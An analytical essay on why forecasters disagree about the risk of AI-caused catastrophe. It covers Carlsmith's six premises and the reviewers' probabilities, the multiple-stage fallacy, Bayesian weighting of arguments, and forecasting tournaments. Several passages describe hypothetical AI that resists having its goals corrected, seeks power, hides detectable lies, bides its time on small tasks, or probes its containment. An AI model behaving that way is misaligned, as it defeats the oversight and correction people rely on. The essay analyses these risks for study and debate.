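Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the fact that developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals by hand. Gradient descent, the training method, adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time until its outputs score well, and many different goals could lead to the same outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced humans who love ice cream. They think the goals that come out of training will be just as hard to predict. In their view, an AI with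 strange goals and far more power than people would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

A wrong goal would matter less if developers could correct it later. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI can overpower humanity from the time after. People can test and change the AI in the earlier period, but it isn't yet the dangerous system. Once it can overpower humanity, they argue, an AI with the wrong goals would resist having them changed, because it would then be less likely to achieve them, and it would win. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their book's conclusion that safety methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

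*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares making advanced AI safe with building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems. Engineers can test a probe on Earth but can't reach it after launch, so a small mistake can end the mission. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thrust in imperial units and another's expected metric ones. A reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, because each round of fission sets off the next. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction. In computer security, attackers search for the one case that the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would combine these difficulties. It would be out of reach, fast and able to improve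 itself, and if its goals were wrong, it would search for gaps in whatever contained it.

Soares adds, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that for alignment to fail, solving it only has to take longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable AI and the first careless use of one. It needn't be the hardest problem anyone has ever faced. Hoping that it will be easy sounds to him like hoping that new code will have no bugs.

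These engineering fields also have many successes. NASA has landed several rovers on Mars since 1999, partly because it could study the missions it had lost. The comparisons support the case for failure by default only if humanity would not survive its first serious mistake with a superintelligence.

### The case for default success

Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the question because they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. They reject the sharp line between before and after AI can take over. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but can't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where a system could resist control in some situations and not in others. They argue that developers could then see the problem and correct it while the system was still too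 weak to take over.

They think this process is already working. OpenAI's language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any single discovery that solved alignment. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it over successive versions.

In their view, the comparison with evolution fails because evolution could select only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent directly adjusts every number in the network, which makes it more like learning in a human brain. A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. This example supports them only in part, because some medieval European merchants who grew up with such a ban wrote contracts that earned interest under another name.

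Barnett and colleagues also call the case for doom untestable. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's friendliness, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. But people know from long experience that few colleagues are poisoners, and nobody has experience of superhuman AI. The stronger part of the complaint is that if a theory makes no predictions about weaker systems, the behavior of those systems can't support it either.

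Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar default for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly, and only to systems that have done well on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. They also don't want safety to depend on an AI having the right goals. They would limit what each system has permission to do, monitor it, and build in fail-safes, as engineers do with other unreliable components.

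### Whether weaker systems teach the right lessons

Both versions of default success rely on early failures being visible. Joe Carlsmith, whose argument about AI scheming was attacked by Belrose and Pope, explained in 2021 why they might not be. A developer who penalises an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect, and the training itself may show it which lies those are. A more capable AI would also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so visible failures could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained.

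This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual handover, since an AI waiting for a better opportunity would do well on the small tasks. They could answer that limited permissions don't depend on the AI's honesty. That answer works as long as the limits hold against a system much more capable than the people who set them, which nobody has tested.

Soares doubts that AI will spend long between harmless and unstoppable, because a small improvement could take it from one to the other. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. He also argues that an AI that had worked out 90% of a design for lethal nanomachines would not have 90% of a weapon. Carlsmith replied that one could say the same about flying, yet the first aeroplanes covered only hundreds of feet in 1903 and took years to fly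 the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. He expected developers to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from, and he thought the image of a big red "deploy" button was misleading.

They also disagreed about whether people would act on what they learned. Soares called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that it wouldn't even lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and expected research bans and intense international coordination to follow. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds but thought it wouldn't happen, because an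 AI able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone.

The central question is whether people can learn what they need to know about more capable AI from failures in weaker systems. Suppose, for example, that the first superhuman AI would have 20 faults, any of which could be fatal, and that each has the same independent chance of appearing in weaker systems and getting fixed there. If that chance is 99%, the probability that engineers remove all 20 faults is 82%, but if it is 90%, the probability is only 12%.

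The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can fix faults that show up in use, such as ignoring instructions. It is much weaker evidence about faults that appear only in an AI strong enough to resist correction, because none of those models was that strong. People who disagree about how many dangerous faults are of the second kind will draw different conclusions from this record, as Paul and Nora did from a passed safety test.

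Developers could partly check this by recording which fixes still work in the next, more capable model. If fixes kept working over many models, that would support Barnett and colleagues' view, though Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue that the last step is different from the earlier ones.

### How the default determines the arithmetic

When people estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, as Growiec and Prettner do, the default affects which steps they list. Someone who expects success asks what would have to go wrong. If catastrophe needs six steps and each has a 70% chance, its probability is:

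0.7⁶ = 12%

Someone who expects failure asks what would have to go right. If survival needs three steps, again at 70% each, the probability of catastrophe is:

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

Both people give every step a 70% probability and are equally unsure about each, but their final odds differ by a factor of 14, or 3.8 bits.

Soares argues that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. To show the same effect in reverse, he lists three things humanity might need to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, though he says these aren't his own numbers.

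Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that once Trump had passed four stages, this reasoning implied only a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put it at 74%. A low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, according to Arbital. The more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

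Yudkowsky's first complaint, which Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is that forecasters forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. This can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 45% chance. Every step then has a 70% chance on average, and multiplying the averages gives 12%. The correct calculation is:

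0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.45⁶ = 37%

Each step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard, so the conditional probabilities rise from 70% for the first step to 94% for the sixth.

The same mistake makes survival look too unlikely. If each of the three steps towards survival has a 95% chance when alignment is easy and a 45% chance when it is hard, the probability of catastrophe is 53%, not 66%. Correcting both chains puts the two people at 37% and 53% and shrinks the gap between them from 3.8 bits to 0.9, so most of their apparent disagreement came from treating connected steps as independent.

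A chain also gives a probability of zero to every route that isn't on the list. Carlsmith objected to Soares's survival chain because people might survive without all three conditions, for example if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. If people had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.2 × 77.5% = 38%. Likewise, a chain of steps towards catastrophe leaves out any catastrophe that happens by another route.

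*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an event seem likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. Ten routes with a true probability of 1% each add up to at most 10%, but a forecaster who gives each 5% could arrive at 50%. According to the post, people rarely add up the probabilities openly and more often just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough.

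### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain for AI catastrophe comes from the report Soares was reviewing, which Carlsmith wrote in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do. He asked whether such systems would seek power against their makers' wishes and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

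Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews, and most reviewers gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. The table compares his figures with those of David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts many claims about existential risk; Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance; and Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

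| Premise | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build such AI by 2070 | 75% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 0.1% | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
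| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 0.5% | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 44% |
| Premises 3 to 6 multiplied | 0.00015% | 1.7% | 10% | 63% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat his figures as very tentative. With low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He regarded 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

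The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), a gap of 24 bits. The median was about 3%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4% in the Alignment Newsletter. The reviewers weren't a random sample of experts, so the median is less informative than the reasons for the spread.

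Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree on the first and last premises. Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's for premise 3, that safe systems would be difficult to build, and 190 times Thorstad's for premise 5, that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. These two premises account for most of the difference between their overall estimates. Both concern what happens by default, including whether ordinary engineering produces safe systems and whether people can correct a serious failure. Garfinkel and Carlsmith differ by no more than a factor of three on any single premise, but Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 13 times Garfinkel's.

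### Whether six stages made the estimate too low

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the number of premises. It lies between the 1.6% that six coin flips would give and the 12.5% that three would give. Soares's own estimates roughly test how much the number of premises matters. He gave 77% for a version of the argument with three premises, and 69% when he quickly estimated all six. The difference is about half a bit, in the direction Yudkowsky's objection implies, but it is tiny compared with the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is weaker evidence because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

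Carlsmith accepted that a chain of premises can mislead when the premises have hidden connections, but he thought some events do require many separate things to happen. For example, it is correct to multiply the probabilities of each part when estimating the chance that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Carlsmith thought AI catastrophe requires at least two separate things, that people build the AI and that everyone then dies or loses power, and he considered three premises close to the minimum.

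Some reviewers thought the six premises left out important routes to catastrophe. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, put catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 30% and any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%. He thought the argument missed cases where people use a dangerous system even though it doesn't look attractive.

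### Where the estimate stands now

In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen from 5% to above 10%. Since then, companies have spent many billions of dollars on AI that can plan and act on its own, so the first two premises look much less doubtful than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise his original estimate only to 10%.

Taking the first two premises as certain would also do little to bring the reviewers together. In the original reviews, Soares's odds of catastrophe were about 800 times Garfinkel's. If both took those premises as certain and kept their other answers, Soares would put catastrophe at 90% and Garfinkel at 1.7%, and the ratio of their odds would still be about 540. Almost all of their disagreement is about what happens once people can build such systems and want to. Their other answers might change, though, because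 those answers covered any arrival date up to 2070, and an early arrival leaves less time for safety research.

Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This figure isn't directly comparable with his earlier ones, because it has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises. He still joined Anthropic to work on the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, and he accepted company shares while acknowledging that they could bias him.

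He also wrote that no developer, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. The best plan he knew of was to hope that aligning a superintelligence doesn't require rapid scientific advances and, if it does, to get weaker AI systems to do much of the research, despite little experience with them and reason to expect faults in their work. He thought this plan more promising than some of its critics did, but "nowhere near good enough".

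## How far abstract argument should move a forecast

Carlsmith's premises and Soares's objections to them both concern machines that nobody had yet built. The third starting assumption on which people differ is how much this kind of reasoning should change an estimate. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants gave it more weight than the skeptics did.

### An argument as a piece of evidence

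Suppose Lena reads an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe and can't find a flaw in it. Suppose also that she had a 90% chance of meeting such an argument if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her experience is then evidence with a Bayes factor of 3, which would raise an estimate from 10% to 25%, but from 0.1% to only 0.3%. Getting from 0.1% to 25% takes a factor of 333. With the 90% unchanged, her chance of meeting such an argument if no catastrophe is coming would have to be below 0.3%.

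Most of the dispute is about the second number, the chance that Lena would meet a flawless-looking argument for a false conclusion. For that to happen, somebody has to write the argument, it has to reach her, and she has to miss the flaw. With AI the first two are close to certain, because many clever people have published on the subject, so the number depends mainly on her skill at finding flaws. If she misses 30% of them, it is about 0.3. If she misses only 1%, it is about 0.01 and the factor is 90, which raises a prior of 10% to 91% and a prior of 0.1% to 8%.

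The problem gets worse as Lena reads more arguments. If she misses 10% of flaws and reads ten independent arguments for a false conclusion, there is a 65% chance that she will miss the flaw in at least one of them. If she then treats that argument as though it were the only one she had read, she will badly overrate it.

### Reasons for distrust

Scott Alexander describes an extreme case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised chronology of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped being persuaded after reading other cranks, who variously traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, and a meteor strike. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but at most one could be right, so Alexander concluded that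 he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. Such a reader is as likely to find an argument convincing if its conclusion is false as if it is true, so the factor is 1 and he should keep his prior.

Alexander limits this to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most others. He also warns that if everyone ignored strange arguments, nobody would notice when a belief everyone shares is wrong.

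Professional philosophers are much better than most people at finding flaws in arguments, and they still don't agree. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that put 30 questions to members of leading departments. On 23 of them, the most popular view had less than 60% support. On the basis of ethics, 26% chose deontology (duties and rules), 24% consequentialism (outcomes) and 18% virtue ethics (character). At most one of these views can be right, so at least 42% of respondents favoured a wrong one. Chalmers also notes that about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 had clear solutions by 2014, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

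But philosophy's record probably makes arguments seem to fail more often than they do. Once people learned how to settle the questions in a field, such as physics or psychology, it split off and no longer counted as philosophy. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) also reports that some philosophers say their questions have no true answers. If they are right, the lack of agreement in philosophy reveals little about arguments over matters of fact, such as whether AI will kill everyone.

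### The record of long-range predictions

Predictions about technology can be checked, and people have counted how many came true. In 2022 the blogger Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were specific enough and old enough to check. All of them did badly. Ray Kurzweil, for example, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the 18th century and a couple of weeks a year in the 19th, and was now growing by almost half a year every year. He concluded that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the American figure was about 0.2 years per year, and the trend was flat or slowing.

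Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favorable verdict the same year in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He used a count by Arb Research of predictions that three science fiction writers had made in their nonfiction, looking at least 30 years ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, were more positive than Karnofsky. They asked army scientists to assess 81 forecasts from the 1990s, some from a novel, about military technology in 2020, and rated the overall accuracy as quite high. They also cite a study of forecasts made in 1967, whose results are in the last two rows of the table.

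| Predictions | Share correct | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Luu |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Luu |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% | Karnofsky |
| Isaac Asimov | 44% | Karnofsky |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% | Karnofsky |
| 1967 forecasts for 2000, computers and communications | about 80% | Kott and Perconti |
| 1967 forecasts for 2000, other fields | under 50% | Kott and Perconti |

I would not lean hard on any of these.

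The scores depend heavily on the scorer. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% on the same Wikipedia list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as incorrect, but a reader of Karnofsky's post reasonably objected, since people reached orbit in 1961.

Converting a hit rate into a Bayes factor also requires knowing how likely the predictions looked before anyone argued for them. If Kurzweil's typical prediction had a 1% chance of coming true before he argued for it, his 7% hit rate means that his argument deserved a factor of about 7. If Asimov's typical prediction started at 10%, his 44% hit rate implies about the same factor. The people with the worst records in the table may therefore have made bolder claims, but nobody recorded how likely those claims looked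 beforehand.

Luu's comparison of forecasting methods may be more useful than the percentages. Forecasters who applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything generally did badly, while those with deep knowledge of a field did better. Arguments about superintelligence are hard to classify this way because many of the people who make them know current AI very well, but nobody has deep knowledge of the systems the arguments are about.

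### Reasons for trust

Some theoretical warnings have been right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) lists a 1974 warning about CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from chemistry that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, 11 years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. They were right about the danger, but their calculation left out the reactions on ice clouds that the hole depended on.

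Molina and Rowland could test the individual reactions in a laboratory. Defenders of the case for AI risk can't run similar tests on a superintelligence, but some say their argument is too short to need them. One reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' summary distrusted long arguments and was more persuaded by the thought that a new class of agents more powerful than people "could end with them on top". The reader called this a kind of base-rate argument from the history of empires, but admitted that the analogy is weak because people get to design the new agents.

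A short argument has fewer places for an error, but it can also make errors harder to see. Carlsmith warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that using very few premises can conceal how many separate things have to be true. The phrase "more powerful than people", for example, covers several of his six premises. Splitting an argument into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can also mislead, as the reviews of his report showed, so an argument's length is a poor measure of its reliability.

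### What to believe if the argument may be unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to use an argument without fully trusting it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

**P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)**

An argument supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds. The reader has to supply the rest. Suppose Lena thinks the argument for AI catastrophe has a 20% chance of being sound, that a sound argument would make catastrophe 50% likely, and that the chance is otherwise 0.1%:

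0.5 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8 = 10%

She thinks the argument is probably wrong, but it still moves her forecast to 10%. The next table shows how her forecast changes with her trust in the argument, and what it becomes if she thinks catastrophe has a 5% chance even when the argument fails.

| P(A) | P(X) if P(X\|not A) is 0.1% | P(X) if P(X\|not A) is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
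| 20% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% | 40% | 41% |

In the middle column, the top row and the 20% row differ by about 6 bits, only because they assume different levels of trust in one argument. To stay below 1% in that column, Lena would have to give the argument less than a 1.8% chance of being sound.

The formula and the Bayes factor are two ways to adjust a forecast for the same argument, so using both would count the argument twice. If Lena has already moved from 10% to 25% because she found no flaw, she can't then use 25% in the formula as the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails.

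Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into three parts: the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and his theory was at fault because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left a reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. As evidence of calculation errors, Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Competent people made all three kinds of mistake in fields with far more data than anyone has about superintelligence.

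### Low estimates also rest on arguments

Ord and colleagues devised the formula for very low estimates, not high ones. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real figure is about one in a million. Their main example was the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One collider ran for five years on a safety argument that ignored the fact that, even if such disasters were common, only people on planets that had escaped them would be around to notice. The corrected analysis still found the risk to be tiny.

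Some arguments for a low p(doom) rely on premises that are missing or open to debate. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, the investor Marc Andreessen holds that claims of AI doom are untestable and self-contradictory, since they involve an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough for a software bug to derail it. He concludes that they are unfounded speculation. But unfounded speculation can turn out to be true, so the argument needs a further premise about how often it does to support a low probability. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes another argument, that AI is dangerous only through human failings, so people should work on those failings and needn't spend much on takeover scenarios. The paper calls the argument's last premise open to debate.

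A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% might be 90% sure of the argument for safety, and put the chance at 10% if that argument failed. The failure term in the formula is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, a hundred times the original estimate. To keep that term to 0.01%, the sceptic would have to be 99.9% sure of the argument. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone who would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the case for doom failed has to be at least 94% sure of that case to estimate 95% overall.

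A sceptic has two good replies. One is that doubt about a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no plausible way it could, so P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, is still negligible. To apply this reply to AI, the sceptic would have to show that every proposed route to catastrophe is just as implausible, which is most of what the two sides are arguing about.

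The other reply is to offer several independent arguments. Physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider was safe because any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if black holes could survive and shed their charge, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments that AI is safe were each 90% reliable and each enough on its own, all three would fail only 0.1% of the time, which would bring the failure term down to 0.01%. But one surprise, such as a sudden jump in ability, could undermine all three arguments a sceptic might offer: that superhuman AI is far off, that society would respond in time, and that killing everyone is physically hard.

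### Whether anyone could measure the second number

Unlike a person's prior on catastrophe, the second number is about arguments in general, so two people could in principle estimate it from past predictions. They would need to know which predictions came true and which had arguments that capable readers of the time couldn't fault. If such arguments existed for 90 of 100 predictions that came true and for 30 of 100 that didn't, the factor would be 3.

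Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often long arguments about the future are wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, notes how little work exists on whether long-range forecasting succeeds at all. Rosenberg and colleagues list as an open question whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more accurately. One of their readers claimed with some confidence that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, but without such a measurement the claim is an impression.

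*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) gives only a partial count of false warnings. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of imaginary risks. They confirmed only four as false alarms and judged about a third to be real risks. But they excluded alarms on which no government acted, such as the claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and many false warnings would be among those. Cox, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), had also objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the analysis could label even nonexistent risks as real.

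A better study would still face the reference class problem, because researchers would have to decide whether arguments about AI belong with Velikovsky's or with Molina and Rowland's. It would also need judges who could assess whether an old argument looked sound at the time without being swayed by the outcome. Shorter forecasts would avoid this hindsight problem. Researchers could collect arguments about the next two years, have readers search them for flaws, and then record which predictions came true. The result might not apply to forecasts for 2100, but it would be better than a guess.

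Agreeing on the argument's Bayes factor would remove only part of the gap between forecasters. If one person gives the argument a factor of 90 and another gives it 1, settling on a shared figure would narrow the gap by 6.5 bits. If their factors are 3 and 1, it would narrow the gap by 1.6 bits. It would not bring Anna and Carl any closer, because they already agree on every Bayes factor.

People can check whether they apply the same standard to all arguments. A reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' summary pointed out that trusting long arguments only when they concern AI would look like special pleading. Alexander's test case is Nick Bostrom's argument that we may well be living in a computer simulation. He has never heard a coherent refutation of it or met anyone who lives as if it were true. Someone who dismisses that argument but gives the one about AI a factor of 90 should be able to explain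 the difference, and so should a sceptic who dismisses both but trusts an equally untested argument that AI will be safe.

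## What happened when forecasters who disagreed shared their arguments

If people's estimates differ because they have different information, the estimates should move closer together once they share it, as happened when Ruth told Tom about the suitcases. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, once in a large tournament and once with 22 people it chose because they disagreed.

### The 2022 tournament

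The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on various risks, forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They could earn money for persuasive arguments, which gave them a reason to share what they knew. The tournament was partly meant to record people's starting beliefs. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says that policy debates rest on forecasts that hardly anyone states, and that it is very hard to find people who say which belief they start from.

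The median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For any AI-caused catastrophe, including disasters short of extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030 (AI systems reached that standard in 2025). That difference is small compared with the one over extinction, so different expectations about the next few years didn't seem to explain the extinction gap.

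Readers of the results suspected that participants had never really shared their reasons. Scott Alexander thought many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI was hype, so he had not been ready to explain why he disagreed. Another, Damien Laird, reported that his team wrote fewer comments as the months went by.

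### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their April and May 2023 study partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

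The skeptics began by reading the case for AI risk, including a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. Between calls they argued on a forum. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics had more to read, and they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

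The forecasters debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. A collapse counted only if it kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI that took control but kept billions of people alive would probably not have counted, however little say those people had. The forecasters' figures are therefore not comparable with the Summit attendees' 25%, which also covered disempowerment.

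The choice of participants probably made agreement harder to reach. The skeptics had already been through a tournament that rewarded persuasion, and anyone who had put the risk above 1% there was ineligible. The study therefore tests whether two firmly opposed groups will converge, not how often people in general change their minds about AI.

### Whether each side understood the other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's summary of them. The lists mostly matched. Both groups wrote that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the case for doom is mostly theoretical, and people can probably keep dangerous systems in check. Both wrote that the concerned group thinks alignment is a hard technical problem, progress is fast,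 base rates are a poor guide to something unprecedented, and competition tempts developers to be careless. In giving the concerned group's arguments, Blake, a skeptic (all the names are aliases), complained on their behalf about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The concerned group's own list included the claim that survival requires many things to go right, several of them unlikely. The skeptics' summary of the concerned view left out this claim, which matters for the argument about defaults. The skeptics could recite the reasons for thinking that particular steps were dangerous, but perhaps had not understood that some of their opponents were multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, not those needed for catastrophe. The evidence for this is thin, because the published list supports the claim with only one person's remark.

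Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group. Some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. A person can also summarise an argument accurately without finding it persuasive. But the test makes it hard to attribute the gap to people not having heard the other side's arguments.

### How far the estimates moved

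The groups' median estimates at the start were 25% and 0.1%, the same as Anna's and Carl's.

| | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Odds gap in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 8.4 |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% | 23.3 | 6.1 |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points and by 0.7 bits, or 8%, in log odds. In percentage points, nearly all the movement came from the concerned forecasters, whose median moved 5 points while the skeptics' moved 0.02. In log odds, the two medians moved by similar amounts, 0.4 and 0.3 bits. The gap between the groups' means barely changed in log odds, because the skeptics' mean fell.

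Even the 0.7 bits overstates the effect of the arguments. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had responded to AI risk better than they had expected. GPT-4 had come out in March, and during the study many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the danger. The participant at the median was one of the three who cited this better response, and went from 25% to 20% because of it. Without that change, the group's median would have stayed at 25%. So the median fell because of news that this participant would have heard without the study.

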